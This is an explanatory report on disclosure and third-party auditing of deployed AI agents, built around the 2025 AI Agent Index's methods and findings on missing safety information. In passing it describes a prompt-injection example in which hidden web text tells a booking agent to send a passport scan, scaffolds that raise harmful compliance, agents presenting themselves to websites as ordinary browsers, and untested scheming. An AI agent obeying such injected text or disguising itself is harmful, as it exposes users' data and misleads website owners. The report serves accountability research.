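# Public disclosure and third-party auditing of deployed AI agents

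## What a deployed AI agent is and what outsiders can learn about it

A deployed AI agent is a product available to customers in which an AI model pursues a goal through several steps and acts on other systems, such as by opening web pages, editing files, filling in forms or spending money. A chatbot that only writes text is not an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a public record of 30 prominent agents, reports that 24 of them came out or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 or 2025. Outsiders learn about these products mainly from what the companies that make them publish. Public disclosure covers all such publishing, whether voluntary or required by law. In third-party auditing, an organisation other than the developer checks a product, or a claim about it, against stated criteria and reports the result.

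### How a model becomes an agent

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book a flight and a hotel for a conference in Lisbon, 12 to 15 November, for under €900. The agent runs on a foundation model, a general-purpose model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. On its own, the model can describe a good itinerary but cannot book it. The developer therefore builds software around the model, called a scaffold or, by many engineers, a harness. The scaffold sends the model the request, standing instructions and a list of tools, which here are a flight search, a browser and a payment form. The model then produces structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The scaffold checks this text, runs the tool if the settings permit it, adds the results to the model's earlier input and calls the model again. This loop repeats through flights, hotels and passenger details until the booking is complete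 or the scaffold stops to wait for the user.

Permissions determine which actions the agent can take and which need the user's approval. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes how a user can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". If payment is set to "needs approval", the traveller sees the fare before any money moves. If it is set to "always allow", the same model output buys the ticket without that check, even if the model has picked 12 December.

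*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed agent as S = (M, H, E), where M is the model, H is the harness with its tools, permissions, memory and logs, and E is the environment, meaning the files, websites and accounts the agent can reach. Other definitions differ slightly. Anthropic counts tools as a separate component, and United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also separates the harness from the environment. All three sources agree that safety depends on the combination and that testing the model alone does not settle whether an agent is safe, which is the point that matters for disclosure.

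A model can ruin the files on a file system only if it has write access to them. A company can filter a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but, as *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out, it cannot filter an email that has already gone out or a payment that has already cleared. The booking agent also reads pages that strangers wrote. A hotel's page might contain hidden text telling the agent to send the traveller's passport scan to some address, an attack known as prompt injection. The scaffold can also change how readily the model refuses. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave the same models plainly worded harmful requests with and without a scientific scaffold. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of the requests on its own, but with 20 to 72% inside three of the five scaffolds. GPT-6-Luna showed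 no rise, and a few combinations of model and scaffold complied slightly less often than the model alone.

### Three kinds of product and five levels of autonomy

Staufer and colleagues divide agents by how people use them. Chat agents, such as ChatGPT Agent, Manus and Claude Code, are chat applications with tools. Claude Code runs in a programmer's terminal but works by conversation. Browser agents, such as Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas, operate a web browser, and the category also includes agents that control a whole computer or phone. Enterprise agents are built by customers on platforms for automating business tasks, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio and ServiceNow. A customer might build one to sort incoming invoices or answer support requests.

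The categories differ in who knows how an agent works. OpenAI makes both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot's enterprise platform, Breeze, runs on OpenAI's models and lets customers configure the agents, so OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer each have part of the information. None of them alone knows enough to publish a full account of the finished agent.

Agents also differ in how much they leave to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and names five levels after the user's role.

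| Level | User's role | Control the product must offer | Example systems, June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Operator | User plans the work and invokes or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent can hand control to each other | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
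| L4 | Approver | Approval step for consequential actions | Manus, Devin |
| L5 | Observer | Emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model and tools the same throughout. At L1 the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked. At L2 the user and agent divide the work using a plan that can be edited. The user might keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any moment. An L3 agent does most of the work but asks for direction, for instance on which literature deserves a closer look. The user can comment but can't take over. An L4 agent consults the user only when it is stuck or needs approval. For example, it picks a format for the report and asks the user to approve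 it, whereas an L3 agent would ask what the report should look like. At L5 the user receives a finished report and an activity log, and can shut the agent off.

Autonomy in this sense is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability and its power to act. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator, which has high autonomy and very little power to act. The autonomy level therefore isn't a measure of risk, since an L5 agent in a sealed test environment may be less dangerous than an L3 agent with access to a company's bank account. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls as the level rises. This is sensible only if the assessor also considers the agent's power to act.

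One product can span several levels in a published record. Staufer and colleagues put Claude Code at L1 to L4, depending on the mode the user selects. (Their Index borrows the scale from Feng and colleagues, and Feng is an author of both papers.) The level names are also easy to confuse with those on an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) discusses alongside the newer one. The older scale calls the AI a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3, while the newer one calls the user a collaborator at L2 and a consultant at L3.

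Feng and colleagues assigned levels to their example systems based on public releases and demonstrations. To check a level properly, they propose an "assisted evaluation". An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without a user and rates it L5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold T. If it falls short, a standby user begins to give approvals (L4), then advice (L3), and so on until the agent reaches T. An outside body could use such results to certify the highest level at which an agent operates. But a weak agent that needs help to reach T gets a lower level than a strong one, even if both were designed to run unattended, so the level depends on capability, which it was meant to exclude.

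### Model cards and system cards

Developers who publish detailed safety information usually do so in a model card or a system card. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses, performance and known limits. A system card describes a system's capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards, and may cover a whole product. Readers cannot tell from the title alone which of the two they have. OpenAI wrote a separate system card for ChatGPT Agent. For Claude Code, the Index entry on safety evaluations cites Anthropic's system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5, because that card has a section on misuse of the model in agents.

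A good card gives methods as well as scores. In the ChatGPT Agent card, for example, OpenAI explains that one of its older test sets had become too easy to reveal small changes in safety, and that it had built a harder one from conversations resembling real use, with language models grading the answers. But the developer chooses the tests and writes up the results. In *ChatGPT Agent*, the outside blog AI Lab Watch objects that the card leaves unclear how OpenAI's results translate into risk and what result would have worried the company.

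### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Take one claim about the booking agent: it never pays without the user's approval.

The weakest evidence for a claim about an agent is the developer's own statement, such as a sentence on a help page. It shows what the company has told its customers, who can complain if the agent does otherwise, but it does not prove that the scaffold works that way. Anthropic concedes that companies test resistance to prompt injection by their own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results.

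A researcher can learn more by comparing an agent's help page, terms of service, system card and demonstration videos than by reading any one of them alone. The comparison can reveal contradictions, differences between rival products, and subjects that a company never mentions. Staufer and colleagues used this method and ran no experiments. They write "None found" where a search turned up no public information, and "None" only where they could confirm an absence. The distinction is necessary because a company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing. For the same reason, AI Lab Watch could report only that OpenAI "apparently" had not tested ChatGPT Agent for scheming, which means covertly pursuing its own goals.

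Researchers can also ask the developer for corrections. An engineer at the company may spot a misreading or point to a page the researcher missed, and can turn a "None found" into a definite yes or no. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to respond; 23% replied in some form, and only four out of 30 made substantive comments. Companies that didn't reply may have agreed, been indifferent or been legally cautious. Replies make the record of a developer's claims more accurate, but they do less to show that the claims are true, since they too are the developer's word. Readers also can't assess the replies, because the researchers promised to keep the correspondence confidential.

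Outsiders can test an agent's behaviour directly. To check a claim that an agent never pays without approval, a tester can open an account, make bookings and watch the payments. One payment without approval refutes the claim, but 100 independent bookings without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% at the usual 95% confidence. Results may also depend on the test environment. In a joint exercise reported by Singapore AISI (2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea each built their own environment to see whether the difference affected their findings. They also built their own scaffolding, so their results concern models working within an agent and apply only partly to commercial products. A low failure rate can also occur because an agent does less work overall. When Bisconti and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 through OpenAI's Codex scaffold, attacks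 produced an unsafe change to a file in 3.8% of cases, but the agent also carried out less of the harmless work.

The strongest evidence comes from an audit with access to internal records. An auditor could read the code behind the approval step, review the company's incident reports and count how many of last month's real payments went through unapproved, none of which an outside tester can do. The finding applies only to the period, version and records the auditor examined, and readers of the report have to trust that the company handed over everything relevant.

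This order applies to claims about how an agent behaves. For other questions, a document is enough. For example, the terms of service state which legal entity sells the product, so an audit would add nothing.

### Entry accuracy, coverage and source truth

A record that researchers compile from such evidence can go wrong in three places.

Entry accuracy means that an entry matches its source. If the help page promises approval for purchases above €100 and the researcher writes "approval for all purchases", the entry is inaccurate, and anyone can correct it by checking the page. In the Index, a second annotator reviewed all 1,350 entries, and the reviewers had to settle discrepancies in 37 of them. That figure measures agreement between annotators, so it doesn't count mistakes they share.

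Coverage is complete if the researchers found all the public information. The Index relies on documents in English and Mandarin. If a company published its safety tests only in Portuguese, its entry might read "None found". That would be an accurate report of the search, but it would mislead readers into thinking the company had published no safety tests.

Source truth is whether the source matches the system. In the Index entry for Claude Code, for example, Anthropic states that its web crawlers and agents obey robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what automated visitors may not fetch. The entry also cites outside reports of very heavy crawling and, in at least some cases, of behaviour that seemed to ignore a site's preferences until new rules had propagated. Even if the researchers copied Anthropic's statement accurately and missed no document, somebody would still have to examine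 the traffic to find out whether the statement is true.

### Who uses the information

A company setting up an agent for its travel desk has to decide which accounts to connect and which actions should require approval. It also has to find out who supplies the guardrails, because many enterprise platforms offer them as optional settings for the customer to configure. A buyer who has read only the model's safety results may assume that safeguards are on when nobody has enabled them. Many buyers ask for compliance certificates, but these cover the vendor's controls, not how its agent behaves.

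Regulators have to decide whether voluntary disclosure is enough, and who should be liable when an agent does harm. The European think tank interface argues that developers should bear more responsibility as agents become more autonomous and users lose control. It cites the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability away from the person in the car once a vehicle is sufficiently automated. Under a similar rule for agents, liability would depend on an agent's level of autonomy, and the developer's own description would be a poor basis for determining that level.

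Researchers use the records to choose which products to test and which claims to check, and to see whether disclosure improves from year to year. Website owners need to recognise an agent to decide whether to admit or block it. Some developers publish the name and network addresses that their agents use, though other software can copy the name. ChatGPT Agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, which a website can check against a key that OpenAI publishes.

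## How the AI Agent Index selects systems and fills its fields

The AI Agent Index has two editions, which differ in the systems they cover and in what they record about each one. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes 67 systems as of 31 December 2024. The second edition, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026 and revised in May, describes only 30 systems, as of 31 December 2025, but covers each in more depth.

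### The first edition

For the first edition of the AI Agent Index, the team searched the web, academic papers, benchmark leaderboards and existing lists from August 2024 to January 2025. It looked for systems with some combination of four traits: reaching a goal without exact instructions, affecting the world with little human mediation, acting as if they pursued an objective, and planning over many steps. The team left out products that were not clearly more agentic than ChatGPT running GPT-4o, such as IBM's watsonx, though the second edition includes IBM's watsonx Orchestrate. As exceptions, the first edition included a few systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as Google's Project Mariner.

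Each system has an "agent card" with 33 fields covering its developer, model, tools, guardrails, tests and connections to other software. The team sent developers their draft cards on a rolling basis and asked for corrections, and 36% of developers replied.

Casper and colleagues found that developers published a lot about how to use their agents and little about safety. Documentation was available for 47 of the 67 systems (70.1%) and code for 33 (49.3%). Only 13 (19.4%) had a public safety policy, six (9%) had public results from external safety tests, and five (7.5%) had public results from the developer's own safety tests. Academic groups raised the overall share of systems with code by releasing it for 16 of their 18 systems. Companies released code for 17 of their 49, or about 35%.

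The team decided not to score developers, partly because a company could raise its score by publishing selective or perfunctory information. It also advised anyone who continued the work to choose between breadth and depth, and the second edition focuses on depth.

### From 95 candidates to 30 agents

Staufer and colleagues began by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each in its research mode, for the most significant agents on the market. One prompt specified that these should be "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". Another gave ChatGPT the list so far and asked what was missing. The team compared the results with the first edition, a leaderboard of agents run by Princeton researchers, and AIAgentsList.com, a directory of more than 600 products. Two experts on the Chinese market advised on gaps. This process produced 95 candidates, from which people made the final selection. Because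 the prompts asked for significant products, a little-known agent was unlikely to reach the list.

A candidate had to meet all four agency criteria:

- Autonomy: it operates at L2 or higher on the five-level scale, so that user and agent at least share the planning and the work.
- Goal complexity: it accepts a high-level task without step-by-step instructions and can reliably make at least three tool calls on its own.
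- Environmental interaction: it has write access to a computer and chooses which tools to use.
- Generality: it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

The agent booking the Lisbon trip would probably meet the Index's inclusion criteria. It makes at least three tool calls: searching for flights, opening a hotel's page and submitting a payment. The same model without its scaffold would not meet the criterion for environmental interaction.

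Next, a candidate had to meet at least one of three impact criteria. The first was public interest, meaning at least 10,000 searches or, for open-source projects, 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The second was a developer worth at least $1 billion. The third was a developer of recognised standing, meaning one that was included in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, belonged to the industry's Frontier Model Forum, or had signed one of two sets of safety commitments, one of them Chinese.

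The team took search estimates for five keywords per product from Ahrefs, a provider of search data. Because searches are hard to attribute to a product, the team had GPT-5.2 propose unambiguous terms, such as "Perplexity comet" rather than "comet". People seldom search by name for an agent inside a larger product, so this measure favours consumer products over enterprise ones. The other two criteria make up for that, but they describe the company and not the product, so a Microsoft agent can qualify even if hardly anyone uses it. The index has no field for an agent's number of users, although Staufer and colleagues call their 30 agents "widely used".

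Finally, an agent had to meet all three practicality criteria. It had to be a publicly accessible product, which ruled out internal tools and limited previews. It had to work with minimal configuration and no software engineering expertise, which ruled out kits for developers. And it had to be able to do general-purpose tasks in practice, however its maker advertised it. The booking agent would fail this last criterion if it could handle only travel.

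Claude Code shows how a product qualifies for the Index. The Index rates it L1 to L4, so its more independent modes meet the autonomy criterion. It can edit files and run commands on the user's computer, which gives it write access and a wide choice of actions. It meets all three impact criteria, though only one is required, with 348,625 searches in its peak month, 50,700 GitHub stars and a developer valued at $183 billion. Anyone can subscribe. Anthropic advertises it as a coding agent, but the team kept it because it can carry out other tasks by writing and running code. It less clearly meets the requirement that users need no engineering expertise, because it runs in a terminal, and the paper does not explain this.

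The AI Agent Index excludes GitHub Copilot. Copilot meets the impact criterion because it belongs to Microsoft, and customers can buy it, but Staufer and colleagues describe it as a narrow, coding-only agent, which means it fails the general-purpose criterion. They published no criterion-by-criterion results for excluded candidates, so readers can't see how Copilot did on agency, or what evidence showed that Claude Code could do general work through code and Copilot could not. The team annotated ambiguous cases in depth before deciding on them, so it may have had more evidence than it published. Other excluded candidates include Cursor, Devin and the legal agent Harvey.

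The AI Agent Index site lists 30 agents from 22 companies, including five from OpenAI. Twelve are chat agents, five are browser agents and 13 are enterprise agents. These categories are loose. Browser Use, whose agent operates a web browser, is listed under enterprise, but the paper's discussion of autonomy groups it with the browser agents. Where a company sold both ready-made agents and a tool for building agents for similar purposes, the team combined them in one entry.

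### The 45 fields and the Claude Code entry

The paper's appendix lists 41 descriptive fields and four that record each product's results on the impact criteria, for a total of 45 fields per system and 1,350 across all 30 systems. The table below lists each field with a shortened version of what the annotators wrote for Claude Code. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting models to tools and data.

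| Category | Field | What the annotator records | Claude Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inclusion | Search volume | Monthly searches for the top five keywords | 348,625 at peak |
| | GitHub stars | Stars for the product's own repository | 50,700 |
| | Market value | Developer's capitalisation or valuation, December 2025 | $183 billion |
| | Important developer | Memberships and commitments that count for impact | Yes |
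| Product | Name | Product name | Claude Code |
| | Short description | Developer's own headline text | "Work with Claude directly in your terminal" |
| | Release date | First release and latest update | 24 February 2025; general release 22 May 2025 |
| | Advertised use | Uses the developer states | Coding agent |
| | Price | Monthly cost per user, and extra charges | $20, $100 or $200 by plan |
| | Who uses it | Types of customer | End users and enterprises |
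| | Website | Product page | Link |
| | Category | Chat, browser or enterprise | Chat |
| Company | Developer | Company name | Anthropic |
| | Legal entity | Registered name | Anthropic, PBC |
| | Incorporation | Legal home and headquarters | Delaware, USA |
| | For-profit status | Corporate structure | Yes, a public benefit corporation |
| | Parent company | Owner, if any | Not applicable |
| | Governance documents | Terms, privacy policy, usage rules | Product page, customer terms, usage policy |
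| | AI safety framework | Company-wide safety policy | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| | Compliance | Standards and laws the company claims to meet | SOC 2, ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and others |
| Technical | Model | Models available, and whether users can choose | Any Claude model |
| | Documentation | Technical documents | Link |
| | Observation space | Information the agent can take in | Files, shell commands, MCP |
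| | Action space | Tools with write access, and whether they need approval | Files, shell commands, MCP |
| | Memory | Types of short- and long-term memory | Layered text files |
| | User interface | Type of interface, and warnings about over-reliance | Chatbot in a terminal |
| | User roles | Whether users design, run, act on or rate the agent | Run, act on, rate |
| | Component access | Licence; access to weights, data, code and scaffold | Closed source |
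| Autonomy | Autonomy level | L1 to L5 | L1 to L4 |
| | User approval | Actions that need approval, and for how long it lasts | Commands, file edits, some file reading |
| | Execution monitoring | How users can see what the agent does | Summarised reasoning and a to-do list |
| | Emergency stop | Ways to halt the agent | Pause or stop at any time |
| | Usage monitoring | Activity and usage statistics | Amount of context used |
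| Ecosystem | Identifies to humans | Whether it tells people other than the user that it is AI; watermarks | Usage policy forbids impersonating a human |
| | Identifies technically | Signatures, network addresses and names sent to websites | Three published names; no fixed addresses |
| | Interoperability | Standards for working with other software | MCP, plugins, skills |
| | Web conduct | Respect for robots.txt; evasion of anti-bot systems | Says it complies; some outside reports differ |
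| Safety | Guardrails | Protections against harmful actions, built in or optional | Training, filters, permissions, confirmations |
| | Sandboxing | Where the agent runs and what isolates it | Sandbox for commands; limits on writing |
| | Risks evaluated | Scope of the risk assessment | Misuse of agents |
| | Internal safety evaluations | Tests, results, and whether they cover the agent or only the model | Section of the Claude Opus 4.5 system card |
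| | Third-party testing | Outside testers and what they tested | Agent red-teaming benchmark from Gray Swan |
| | Benchmarks | Capability results from the developer | Claude Opus 4.5 system card |
| | Bug bounty | Programme and disclosure policy | Yes |
| | Known incidents | Safety incidents in 2025 | Cyber espionage campaign |

Much of this is easy to verify against a web page. The price is an exception, because the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* page lists it as a run of numbers without currency or plan names. Only the copy in the paper is clear.

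Some fields make sense only when read together. The Claude Code entry lists commands, file edits and reading outside the starting directory as actions that need user approval, so a reader might conclude that a person approves every edit. But according to the autonomy field, Claude Code takes several steps without asking when an auto-approve mode is on. The user also has to turn on the sandbox with a command, so a company that bought Claude Code because of the word "sandboxing" could easily run it without a sandbox. The entry does list a separate limit, that the agent can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders.

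The guardrails field begins with a long quotation from Anthropic about Claude in general, which includes a blocklist of risky websites and confirmations before purchases. A sentence on Claude Code itself follows, stating that by default it can read but not edit. The entry does not specify how much of the general list applies to a coding tool in a terminal, or which of the three published names for "Claude-related" web activity Claude Code uses.

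The annotators found no direct answer on whether Claude Code tells other people that it is an AI. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to use Claude to impersonate a human, and the annotators inferred that customers must not hide the AI's identity. This is a fair reading, and they mark it as an inference, but a rule for customers doesn't establish that Claude Code adds a notice to an email it drafts and sends.

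Four of the eight safety fields rely on one document, the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5. Under the annotation guide, tests of a foundation model alone don't count as tests of an agent unless someone has "properly contextualized" them. The annotators evidently accepted the card's section on misuse of agents as meeting this condition. The technical part of the same entry says that users can choose any Claude model, so the card may not cover the agent when it runs on another model.

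The incident field contains a link and a few words about an espionage campaign, but no description of what Claude Code did in it. It counts as filled, just like the long guardrails field. Across the Index, the fields that contain information average 14 words.

Staufer and colleagues chose Claude Code as their sample entry because it was so well documented. Every field is filled in, so the entry doesn't show how they record missing information in the Index.

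### Who fills the fields, and from what

Seven of the paper's nine authors did the annotation. Each took whole categories of fields and filled them in for every agent. One person therefore judged the sandboxing of all 30 products by the same standard, for example, which makes the products easier to compare. But perhaps nobody studied any one product in full, and some fields are hard to understand alone. In the Claude Code entry, for instance, a reader needs the autonomy field to understand the approval field.

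The annotators used documentation, websites, governance documents, published papers, help pages and recorded demonstrations. They also checked companies' trust centres, web pages that collect security documents and may include penetration test reports. The guide required a source for every field, with a timestamp for videos, and the team archived the linked web pages. Anyone can therefore check an entry against the original page, even if the company has since changed it.

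The annotators opened accounts and explored the products where they could, but they ran no experiments, such as sending an agent to a website to see how it identified itself. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code. These limits made the work feasible for 30 products and kept the entries comparable, since outsiders can inspect the code of only some of the products.

For enterprise platforms, which customers use to build many different agents, the annotators described the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up and noted the default settings. If a platform lets customers remove an approval step, the entry describes the agent without that step, even if most customers keep it. These entries therefore show what a platform allows, but they can mislead a reader who wants to know what a typical customer runs.

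After a second annotator had reviewed every entry, the team used GPT-5.2 to look for errors. For each field of each agent, the model searched the web for primary sources such as official documentation and press releases. Its prompt contained the field's definition, the existing entry and a warning not to use information about the foundation model, the parent company or related products. A second call to the model turned the findings into a proposed entry with links, a confidence rating of high, medium or low, the reason for that rating, and any discrepancies with the existing entry. An annotator then compared the two versions side by side, checked every source by hand and changed the entry where necessary.

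This check could catch an outdated price or a help page that both annotators had missed. But it was not an independent second annotation, because the model had the existing entry before it searched and may have tended to confirm it. It would have been cleaner to have the model fill some fields without seeing the entries and then count the disagreements. The paper doesn't report how many entries the check changed.

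### Marks for absence

Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when a search turns up nothing, "None" when an absence is confirmed, and "Not applicable" when a field does not fit the product, as with the parent company field for Anthropic, which has no parent company. Confirmed absences must be rare, because companies have little reason to publicize what they haven't done.

The annotators' working guide defines "None found" differently from the paper. Under the guide, annotators write "None found" when they are confident that the information doesn't exist, and "UNSURE" when it might exist somewhere. In the paper, "None found" means only that the search found nothing, and this weaker meaning is the safer one to assume. Neither the guide nor the instructions for GPT-5.2 mention "None". Staufer and colleagues also give "None" and "None found" the same grey in their overview chart, so readers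 can tell them apart only in the individual entries.

### Letters to the companies

On 12 December 2025 the team emailed every company with an agent in the Index. The email introduced the project, linked to a read-only copy of the draft entries, explained what "None found" meant and invited corrections by 11 January 2026. The team promised to use the confidential correspondence only to improve the database's accuracy, and in return asked the companies not to share the draft before publication.

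The timing was awkward because the reply period included Christmas and New Year, when the person who knows how an agent handles approvals may well have been on holiday. The drafts also went out 19 days before the Index's cutoff of 31 December, so a company could approve an entry and then change its product before the cutoff.

Fewer companies replied than in the first edition. Staufer and colleagues attribute the drop to the academic groups in the earlier sample, which had been quick to answer. The team incorporated the comments it received into the final entries, but the paper doesn't identify which entries changed. The researchers wrote every entry themselves, whereas developers may write their own reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

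### Why the two editions don't form a trend

The second edition has 41 descriptive fields, up from 33 in the first. Sixteen are new, 16 come from old fields that the team modified, split or merged, and nine are unchanged. The team dropped eight old fields. The first edition had separate fields for who carried out an outside test, what access they had and what they found, while the second has a single field for third-party testing. It also adds a field for known incidents and drops the one for development cost.

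The meaning of "None" also changed between editions. Casper and colleagues wrote "None" or "Unknown" when no information was available, whereas the second edition uses "None" for a confirmed absence. Anyone who merged the two datasets without adjusting for this would treat missing information in the 2024 record as confirmation that a safeguard did not exist.

The largest obstacle to comparing the two editions is that they chose systems differently. In the first edition, 13 of 67 systems (19%) had a public safety policy. In the second, a year later, 15 of 30 (50%) refer to a safety framework. But 18 of the earlier systems came from universities. If none of those had a policy, the share among company systems was already 27% (13 of 49). The second edition also admits products because their developer is worth a billion dollars or has signed safety commitments, and such developers are more likely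 than start-ups to have a written safety framework. Some companies may well have published more during 2025, but the two percentages can't show how many.

Staufer and colleagues call their edition "a revision rather than a reiteration" and limit their comparison with the earlier edition to broad patterns, such as the shortage of safety information in both. To measure a trend, researchers could take the products that appear in both editions and annotate the 2024 versions again using the new definitions. Much of the material still exists because both teams archived their web sources.

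### Corrections and later editions

Staufer and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in June 2026 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. By late August, no 2026 edition of the AI Agent Index had appeared, and its *2025 Edition* page still showed the same number of agents and fields. Anyone can report an error or an omitted agent through a form on the site.

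The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page listed no corrections in July 2026. The team may have received none, or may have changed entries without logging the changes publicly. Readers can check whether an entry has changed by comparing the site with the full dataset, which the team deposited on Zenodo, a research data archive.

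## What the 2025 Index found and how accurate its figures are

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 (17%) of the Index's 1,350 fields. Most of these blanks concern safety. Of the 240 safety fields (eight for each of the 30 agents), 135 (56%) are blank, compared with 92 (8%) of the other 1,110. A customer can usually learn what an agent costs, which company sells it and which tools it can use, but rarely who has tested it or what the tests showed.

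### Which safety information is missing

Enterprise agents have the highest share of blank safety fields (69 of 104, or 66%), followed by browser agents (24 of 40, or 60%) and chat agents (42 of 96, or 44%). Individual products vary far more than the categories do. Claude Code has information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer each have it in only one. Manus is on the team's list of agents with known incidents, so its one filled field must be the incident field.

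A blank in the incident field can mean that an agent had no known incidents. The team recorded incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents. If the other 22 all count towards the 135 blanks, then without the incident field, 113 of the remaining 210 safety fields are blank. That is 54%, which is still a majority but a smaller one.

Staufer and colleagues also count how many agents have public information on particular practices. For guardrails, third-party testing and internal results, they report the number of agents without it, so the table shows 30 minus that number.

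| Public information on | Agents (of 30) |
| --- | --- |
| Guardrails | 21 |
| Bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Sandboxing | 9 |
| Capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Known incidents | 8 |
| Third-party testing | 7 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |

So 25 agents have no public internal safety results, and 23 have no public information on third-party testing.

The counts in the table sum to 77, but 135 of the 240 safety fields are blank, which leaves 105 filled. The table omits one field, on the types of risk evaluated, which would need an entry for 28 of the 30 agents to account for the difference. That is unlikely, since 25 agents disclose no internal safety results. The team probably applied a stricter standard in these counts than in its chart of filled fields, so that a few words could fill a field without counting as documentation of the practice. For example, the sandboxing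 field on the AI Agent Index's *Browser Use* page contains only a note that a sandbox "appears to be recommended but not required". If the standards did differ, the 105 filled fields overstate how much outsiders can learn.

Public safety information is scarcer for the kinds of agent that act more independently. Staufer and colleagues put chat assistants at autonomy levels L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5, although their own chart marks one browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, at L2 to L4. Enterprise platforms are at L1 to L2 while a customer designs an agent, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change, with nobody involved while it works. The AI Agent Index found no documented way to stop four agents that run autonomously (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n). Of the 13 agents it lists as having "frontier levels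 of autonomy", only four have public safety evaluations of the agent itself.

Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 agents disclose by default that they are AI. They write that most agents do not disclose this by default, but that goes further than their evidence because they did not test the agents' behavior. Some of the 21 may well identify themselves. The evidence on web traffic is firmer. Six agents explicitly present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, so their visits resemble a person's. Seven publish stable names and network addresses that websites can check.

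### Three model families

Almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The exceptions are mainly Chinese, since Staufer and colleagues report that only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers run their own models. Five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China, so if all five use Chinese models, "almost all" can mean at most 25.

Because of this dependence, many products from other companies are affected at once if OpenAI raises its prices, suffers an outage or releases a model that resists attacks less well. The dependence also lets evaluators learn something about most of the market by concentrating on a handful of models, though they would still have to test each agent with its own scaffold and tools.

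Nine of the 13 enterprise platforms let customers choose between models from different providers. This makes customers less dependent on any one provider but makes the product harder to document, since the vendor would have to repeat its safety tests for each model.

### The comparison between the United States and China

US-incorporated companies make 21 of the agents and Chinese companies make five. Of the other four, two come from Germany, one from Norway and one, Manus, from a company registered in the Cayman Islands. Staufer and colleagues report that only one of the five Chinese agents has a published safety framework and only one has documented compliance with standards such as SOC 2. Their chart's caption names Z.ai as the exception. According to the chart, 76% of the US agents have a safety framework and 95% have compliance standards.

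The same chart appears to give the Chinese agents 40% for safety frameworks, or two of five. This is probably a mistake, because the paper's other figures support one of five. According to the paper, ten of the 30 agents have no safety framework documentation, so 20 have some. The chart's percentages for the US and the remaining countries correspond to 16 and three of those 20, which leaves one Chinese agent.

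The Chinese figure covers only five agents, so one company can change it by 20 percentage points. Two native Chinese speakers reviewed the coverage of safety frameworks, including those available only in Mandarin, which makes it less likely that the difference is due to language alone. But the AI Agent Index warns that the difference "may reflect documentation practices rather than absence". A Chinese developer may meet a standard without saying so on an English or Chinese product page. The figures are therefore much stronger evidence of what these five developers publish than of how safe their agents are.

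The paper's overall figure for safety frameworks needs a similar correction. Staufer and colleagues write that only half of agent developers publish them, but the count is 15 of 30 *agents*, which come from 22 companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make ten of the 30. If those ten are among the 15, as seems likely, the other five come from at most five more companies, so the 15 would represent at most eight of the 22 developers, or 36%. The count of 15 also covers only agents that refer to a framework such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Of the remaining 15 agents, ten have no documentation and five are in neither group, presumably because their developers publish something less specific.

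### Safety-washing or documentation habits

Staufer and colleagues interpret the missing evidence as a weaker form of "safety washing", in which companies publish high-level safety and ethics frameworks but disclose only selected parts of the evidence outsiders need to assess the risk. The numbers fit the first half of this description. Fifteen agents refer to a safety framework and only five have public internal safety results, so at least ten have a framework but no public results.

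The second half, that companies select what they disclose, is harder to establish. Staufer says in a February 2026 University of Cambridge press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, that developers are much more forthcoming about what their agents can do than about safety. That is true of product features, but the gap is small for test results. Nine agents have published capability benchmarks, and five have published internal safety results. A company that hid bad safety results to attract customers would presumably still advertise good capability scores, yet 21 agents have no published benchmarks. Many of their developers may simply not publish test results of any kind.

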